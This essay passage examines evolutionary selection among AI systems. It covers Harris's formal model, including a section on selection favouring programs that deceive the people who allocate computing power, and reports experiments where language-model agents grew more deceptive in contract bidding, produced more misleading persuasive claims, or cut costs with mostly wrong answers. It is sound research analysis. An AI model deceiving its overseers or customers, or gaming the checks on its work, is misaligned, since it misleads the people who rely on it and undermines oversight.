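Gorillas, beetles and clams are only stand-ins for AI, but researchers have begun to study selection among AI systems themselves. In April 2026 the neuroscientist Kenneth Harris published *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, which is close to the formal model that Cowen wanted from Hendrycks. That October, *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) described an experiment in which AI agents earned money, went bankrupt and left copies of themselves.

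People don't compete with the AI systems in either study, so neither tests displacement itself.

### When selection raises fitness

Harris begins with biology. The Price equation, which Hendrycks also uses, gives the change in the average of any trait from one generation to the next:

Δz̄ = Cov(f/f̄, z) + E(z′ − z)

Here z is the trait, f is an individual's fitness, f̄ is the average fitness, and z′ is the average trait among that individual's offspring. The first term is the effect of selection. It is positive for height, for example, if taller plants leave more seeds. The second term is the average difference in the trait between offspring and their parents, weighted by each parent's number of offspring.

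If the trait is fitness itself and offspring are exactly like their parents, the second term is zero and the equation becomes

Δf̄ = Var(f) / f̄

This is a version of the fundamental theorem of natural selection, which the statistician Ronald Fisher published in 1930. Variance is never negative, so average fitness can't fall. It keeps rising until only the fittest of the original types remain.

In a population where half the individuals leave one offspring each and half leave three, fitness has a mean of 2 and a variance of 1, so the theorem predicts that mean fitness will rise by 0.5. Counting offspring gives the same answer, because the type that leaves three makes up three-quarters of the next generation, which brings the mean to 2.5.

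If 40% of the better type's offspring are instead born as the worse type, selection still adds 0.5 to average fitness, but mutation subtracts 0.75 × 0.4 × 2 = 0.6, so average fitness falls from 2 to 1.9. The better type makes up 45% of the new generation, and its share keeps falling until it levels off at 40%. At that point selection still favors the better type in every generation, but mutation cancels the gain.

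Fisher's guarantee also needs a constant environment. If a drought halves everyone's offspring, average fitness falls, however well selection is working.

### Survival of the flattest

Mutation can even make the fittest type lose. Biologists often picture fitness as a landscape in which each point is a combination of traits and its height is fitness. A population gathers around a peak, but mutation scatters its offspring down the sides. If the peak and the scatter both have the shape of a bell curve, the population multiplies in each generation by

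λ = f_max × (2 / (2 + ν + √(ν² + 4ν)))^(d/2)

where f_max is the height of the peak, d is the number of traits that can mutate, and ν is the variance of the mutations divided by the squared width of the peak.

With ten traits, a population on a tall, narrow peak of height 10, where ν is 1, changes by a factor of 10 × 0.382⁵ ≈ 0.08 each generation, so it shrinks by 92%. A population on a low, broad peak of height 2, where ν is 0.01, changes by a factor of 2 × 0.905⁵ ≈ 1.21, so it grows by 21%.

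| Traits that can mutate | Tall, narrow peak | Low, broad peak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.18 | 1.90 |
| 3 | 2.36 | 1.72 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 1.64 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 1.21 |

The population on the tall peak wins when there are few traits to get wrong. With four or more traits, too many of its offspring miss the top. Harris notes that experiments with viruses have confirmed this effect, which biologists call survival of the flattest.

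By analogy, an AI system that works very well only when every detail is right could lose to a mediocre one that still works after careless editing. But the formula assumes that mutations are random and equally likely in either direction. An AI system that designs its own successor makes large changes on purpose and is unlikely to return to an old design. Harris concludes that we should not expect self-designing AIs to reach any kind of steady state, although the biological model does.

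### A tree of programs

Harris replaces the landscape with a tree that branches forever to describe self-designing AIs. Each program on the tree proposes successors, with probabilities that depend only on its code. There are more than 10 to the power of 2.4 trillion possible one-terabyte programs, and nearly all of them would crash or do nothing.

People can't control which successors a program proposes, but they decide how much computing power its descendants get, and that allocation is the program's fitness. People therefore act as breeders in this model, which has no human population that could shrink. However capable the AIs on the tree became, the model would have no way to represent people losing their jobs, votes or food.

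Fitness doesn't have to rise on such a tree. If each program proposes only one design, slightly worse than itself, there is nothing to select between, and fitness can fall to zero. Harris points out that an intelligent system might design worse successors, odd as that seems, because a temporary decline might be a necessary step toward something better.

### Which lineages last

A program's own fitness is a poor guide to how its descendants will do. What matters in the long run is the lineage exponent,

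g = lim Z(s)^(1/s) as s → ∞,

where Z(s) is the size of the program's line of descent after s generations. It is the average factor by which the line multiplies per generation, over an unlimited time.

If one program has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, its exponent is 1. If a second program has a fitness of 1 but its descendants have a fitness of 1.2, its exponent is 1.2. The first program's line of descendants is three times as large after one generation, but the second's overtakes it in the eighth.

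The average is geometric, so bad generations count heavily. A line that alternates between doubling and shrinking to 60% of its size has an arithmetic average fitness of 1.3, but it grows by only about 10% a generation. A line that starts at the same size and has a constant fitness of 1.2 is about six times as large as the first after 20 generations.

Something similar happens with real coding agents. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) reports that its agents raised their score on a set of software problems from 20% to 50% over 80 rounds of rewriting. When the agent that did the rewriting stayed the same, progress soon slowed. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) describes a later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, whose designers found that an agent's current score did not always match its potential for further improvement, so they began judging agents by their descendants instead.

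That potential is hard to measure. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) describes a test that compared an agent discovered by AI with one that people engineered, using each to improve other agents from the same starting point. After three runs each, the results were 0.780 and 0.782, which the researchers called inconclusive.

Harris proves that a lineage's exponent can never exceed its ancestor's. In one of his examples, every program has two possible successors, one slightly fitter and one slightly less fit, and these steps in fitness get smaller with each generation. The first program has a fitness of 1. A lineage that begins with a step up can approach a fitness of 2, while one that begins with a step down can never get above 1, even if every later step is up. The first step matters this much because later steps are smaller, and nobody knows whether the steps in AI development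 will also shrink.

### Takeovers and comebacks

Some lineages never settle on a single growth rate. For these, Harris defines an upper exponent, the highest long-run average the lineage keeps returning to, and a lower exponent, the lowest. If a group's lower exponent is greater than its rivals' upper exponent, it takes over, and the rivals' share goes to zero. If only its upper exponent is greater than the rivals' upper exponent, it survives and its share comes close to 100% again and again, but the rivals may come back in between.

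For example, one lineage might alternate between stretches in which it only replaces itself and stretches in which it doubles every generation. The stretches last 2, 4, 16, 256, 65,536 generations and so on, each the square of the one before. Its rival grows by 50% every generation. After 278 generations, the first lineage outnumbers the rival by more than 10²⁹ to 1. The rival catches up about 167 generations later and builds an even larger lead before the first starts doubling again, and the two continue to alternate in the lead forever.

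These comebacks are possible because the model lets a population share become as small as you like. Among a million real programs, a lineage with a share of one in 10²⁹ would be gone. But software is easier to bring back than an extinct animal, since someone may have saved a copy, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive.

### Getting an end state back

Harris needs two more assumptions to guarantee that fitness reaches its maximum. First, fitness must have an upper limit. Second, every program must have at least a fixed chance η of producing a "locked" copy, which has the same fitness and only ever copies itself, a condition he calls η-locking. Then the population's average fitness converges to the highest reachable value, and almost every program ends up close to it.

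Locked copies can overtake a less fit rival even when η is small. Suppose a program has a fitness of 2, but 99% of its successors are useless and only 1% are locked copies (η = 0.01). A rival has a fitness of 1.5 and produces only exact copies of itself. The locked copies outnumber the rival's line after about 16 generations. If η is one in a million, they need about 48.

A weaker condition gives each program only a chance η of producing a successor at least as fit as itself. Long-run average fitness then can't fall below η times the maximum, but fitness may swing up and down forever. Locking prevents these swings by keeping a permanent stock of good copies.

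Eventually, locked copies make up almost the whole population, so nearly all self-design stops. The proof also requires a locked copy to keep its original fitness forever. A program that people find useful in 2026 would have to be just as useful in 2126. This is a precise form of the equilibrium assumption. In Harris's theory, it is an extra condition that doesn't follow from selection, and without it his model allows endless reversals.

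If fitness has no upper limit, low-fitness programs can remain common even with locking. Each new fittest program might be so much fitter than the last that its descendants vastly outnumber all the earlier locked copies. If 98% of those descendants have low fitness, so will almost 98% of the population for a while, and this can happen again each time a new fittest program appears.

High average fitness may also do people little good. Harris shows that if a program's expected benefit varies smoothly with its fitness and stays within limits, the average benefit converges too. But this doesn't hold if one bad program can do unlimited damage, since even a small chance of such a program could outweigh all the benefits.

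### Selection for deception

The most worrying result in Harris's theory concerns programs that mislead the people who allocate computing power. In his model, a program's fitness is the sum of two parts, one from real capability and one from deception, which evolve independently. With η-locking and a limit on fitness, the population converges on programs that are as capable and as deceptive as possible. If capability can contribute at most 10 and deception at most 2, these programs score 12.

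This supports Hendrycks's worry about concealment, since it requires no motive to deceive. But adding the two parts means deception never hurts a program. If people caught a deceptive program some of the time and gave its descendants nothing, a program that scored 12 would do worse than an honest one that scored 10 once the chance of catching it exceeded one in six. The theorem shows what happens if deception gives programs an advantage, and whether it does depends on how well people check.

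Harris suggests allocating computing power by automatic tests, such as performance on a well-defined task, instead of by human judgment. Programs might still learn to exploit flaws in the tests, but selection would no longer specifically favor programs that fool people. The Darwin Gödel Machine already works roughly this way. This would be harder for an AI that gives medical advice or runs a company, because people disagree about what a good result is.

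The model leaves out communication between AIs, alliances, and AIs' responses to what people do. It also rules out merging two programs, although companies routinely borrow from each other. Harris presents the model as a first step and his conclusions about alignment as provisional.

### A market for arithmetic

Pilgrim and colleagues tested selection on real language models. They gave 20 agents problems such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. Each agent started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong.

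In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In the other, wrong answers were free, but each token (a short piece of text) that an agent produced cost one unit. An agent went bankrupt when its balance fell below zero, and the experimenters replaced it with a new agent whose prompt was rewritten from that of one of the five most profitable survivors. In a third, neutral condition, no money changed hands. Each round, the experimenters removed two agents at random and replaced them with rewritten copies of randomly chosen agents.

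Each condition had ten runs of 25 rounds. The agents got no feedback and had no memory, and nobody told them the payment rules. The model that rewrote the prompts didn't know the rules either, so neither it nor the agents could have planned to game the market.

| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round | Founding lineages left, out of 20 | Share of the largest lineage |
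|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 | 5.1 | 47% |
| Charge per token | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 | 1.3 | 93% |
| No selection | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 | 6.7 | 32% |

The fall to 10% happened in a market that rewarded short answers, not wrong ones. Language models do arithmetic better when they write out the steps, so prompts that discouraged writing also made the answers worse. Across 1,751 agents, accuracy and token use had a correlation of 0.82. Biologists call these correlated traits, and selection on one also changes the other. Successful prompts included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory" in the token market, and "Double-check your calculations" in the accuracy market.

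### Selection, luck and rewriting

Accuracy also rose in the neutral condition, from 38% to 67%. Ten runs are too few to rule out chance. The rise may also have occurred because the model tends to make prompts more careful whenever it rewrites them. That would be the second term of the Price equation, a change between parents and offspring that doesn't depend on which parents succeed.

Selection probably accounts for more of the 57-point rise in the accuracy market than the 28 points left after subtracting the neutral condition's 29-point rise. The accuracy market lost only 0.74 agents a round, compared with two in the neutral condition, so its prompts went through less rewriting. The token market is easier to compare with the neutral condition because it lost nearly as many agents, 1.99 a round. Its accuracy fell even though rewriting, if anything, would have raised it.

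In the neutral runs, which had no selection, about 13 of the 20 founding lineages disappeared by chance alone. In the token market, the final population descended from a single founder in eight of the ten runs. That founder need not have had the best prompt, because its descendants could all owe their success to one lucky rewrite later on.

Selection changed the agents in both markets without requiring a settled end state, and the payment rules suggest how close each market came to one. In the market with fines, an agent breaks even if it is right 80% of the time. The final population averaged 94%, so most agents were probably safe from bankruptcy. With few bankruptcies, selection could change the population little further. As in Alchian's account of firms, agents only had to be profitable to survive. In the token market, an agent breaks even at 100 tokens, but the final population averaged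 160. The average agent was still losing money when the experiment stopped, so token use might have fallen further.

Pilgrim and colleagues say that the agents in the token market resemble Hendrycks's selfish AIs because they keep costs low while giving mostly useless answers. The comparison is fair, but these agents survive only because the market keeps paying 100 units per answer even though nine in ten are wrong. A real customer who checked would soon leave. The result applies better to work that customers can't or don't check, such as a summary of a long report they haven't read.

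The payment rules also never changed during a run, and the agents never traded, talked or competed over prices. A successful agent affected others only when its prompt was used to create a replacement. The experiment therefore can't show what happens when a market starts rewarding something else, or when one agent's strategy makes another's fail.

### Experiments that reward persuasion

Other experiments have rewarded language models for winning over an audience. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small models write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two versions, and a simulated audience of 20 people chose between them. The researchers then trained the model on the winning versions. In the training method shown here, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments.

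| Problem | Model | Before training | After training | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading sales claims | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.27% | +40% |
| Misleading sales claims | Llama | 2.28% | 2.60% | +14% |
| False election claims | Qwen | 5.70% | 7.23% | +27% |
| False election claims | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% | +26% |
| False social media claims | Qwen | 1.66% | 4.79% | +189% |
| False social media claims | Llama | 7.78% | 5.53% | −29% |

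The changes look larger in relative terms than in absolute terms. Llama's rise in misleading sales claims, for example, amounts to about one extra misleading pitch in 300. Still, most of the changes go in the same direction, and the models became more persuasive. Llama's trained pitches beat its old ones about 56% of the time, both with simulated customers and with real people. The experiment is closer to a single round of breeding than to an evolving population, so it provides little evidence about where repeated competition would lead.

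In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), AI agents bid for contracts. An AI client chose a winner but could not check the bidders' claims. After one session, each agent reviewed it and rewrote its own instructions. When nothing in the instructions mentioned deception, GPT-5's success rate rose from 6% to 48%, and the share of its turns containing a deceptive claim rose from 64% to 78%.

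Ying and colleagues call deception an "evolutionarily stable strategy", the term Hendrycks takes from Maynard Smith. Testing this would require putting a few honest agents into a deceptive population and seeing whether honesty spread, but their experiment had only one round of revision and no population. The agents were also deceptive from the start, since GPT-5 had already told at least one falsehood in 94% of its sessions. When the researchers steered the agents toward honesty, one model won every contract, though it still made deceptive claims in roughly 40% of its turns. The client never found out the truth, so lying could not hurt an agent's reputation.

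An older experiment shows that selection can also favor generosity. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, had 12 agents give each other money, with every gift doubled in value. After 12 rounds the richer half survived, and new agents learned from the survivors' strategies. Over ten generations, agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became much more cooperative in three runs out of five, while those built on GPT-4o became less cooperative.

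Generosity in the first generation may have determined which Claude runs succeeded. Agents in that generation gave away an average of 50%, 53% and 54% of their money in the three successful runs, and 44% and 47% in the other two. If early generosity made no difference, the three most generous runs would still be the three successful ones by chance one time in ten, so this is weak evidence that the outcome depends on how a run starts. The experiment also had no neutral condition, and Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that new Claude agents may simply tend to be more generous than the ones they learn from.

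### Opponents that keep changing

The closest thing to a test of changing conditions uses Core War, a 1980s game in which small programs share a computer's memory, as in Tierra, and try to make each other crash. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) had a language model write and modify these programs, and kept the ones that performed best.

Programs evolved against an opponent that stayed the same became specialists. The researchers evolved one program against each of 294 programs written by people. Together the evolved programs beat or tied 283 of them, but a typical one beat or tied only 28%. The researchers then ran the process for many rounds, in which each new program also fought the earlier winners. The programs gradually became better against opponents they had not faced before.

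Across 96 separate runs, the programs also became more alike in how they fought, though not in their code. This is a better example of convergence than the shared habits of today's chatbots, because the runs started from different programs. But the convergence was weak, and Kumar and colleagues estimate that completing it would take an exponentially growing number of rounds. Changes within each run were also bound to slow, because one new opponent makes less difference when there are already many.

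Some programs formed rock-paper-scissors cycles, like the three species of algae in Huisman and Weissing's model. Having each new program fight up to ten previous winners instead of only the latest reduced the number of cycles by 77%. So a population that keeps facing past opponents may be less likely to cycle. In a real market, old competitors usually disappear, and a strategy that failed against them may work again.

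### Adding people to the experiment

These experiments have covered selection among AIs and, to some extent, changing opponents, but none includes people who could lose. Some useful parts of such an experiment already exist. In *Economy of Minds* (2026), agents that make other agents' work more valuable earn more, last longer and produce more variants. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), agents look for energy in a simulated world and reproduce without being told to. But *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies* (2026), a review of simulated economies, notes that the rules of the market stay fixed even where agents develop new strategies as they trade.

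A test of displacement could start with 100 small businesses, half run by people and half by AI agents, competing for orders from customers with a limited budget. When a business ran out of money, a new one would take its place. New AI businesses would inherit rewritten prompts from profitable ones, and new human owners would get advice from successful predecessors. A neutral version, in which the same number of businesses closed at random, would show how much of the result was due to luck and rewriting.

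The rules would alternate in some runs, say between rewarding low prices and rewarding accuracy. Suppose the ratio of AI to human businesses grows by 20% in a round under the first rule and shrinks by 10% under the second. Under the first rule alone, AI businesses would go from 10% of the market to 90% in about 24 rounds. With the rules alternating every round, this would take about 114 rounds, because the ratio grows by only 8% every two rounds. If an experiment stopped after 25 rounds, as Pilgrim's did, this delay could look like coexistence.

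To find out whether change itself protects people, the researchers should compare the alternating market with one in which AI businesses have a steady advantage of 3.9% a round. The average advantage is the same, so AI should take over at the same speed in both. If people lasted longer in the alternating market, something other than the average must be helping them. It could be savings, because of the storage effect, and repeating the runs without savings would test this.

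Other runs would start with five human businesses among 95 run by AI, to see whether human businesses can recover when they are rare. Runs with these numbers reversed would show whether a few AI businesses can enter a market full of established human ones.

The last part would test the ratchet. Businesses would vote on the market's rules, with one vote per person in some runs and votes in proportion to revenue in others. Once people's share of orders had fallen to a fifth, the researchers would remove the AI businesses' advantage and see whether people won back their share. If they did so only in the runs with one vote per person, a temporary advantage would have been enough to take control from them, and the voting rule would have caused the loss.
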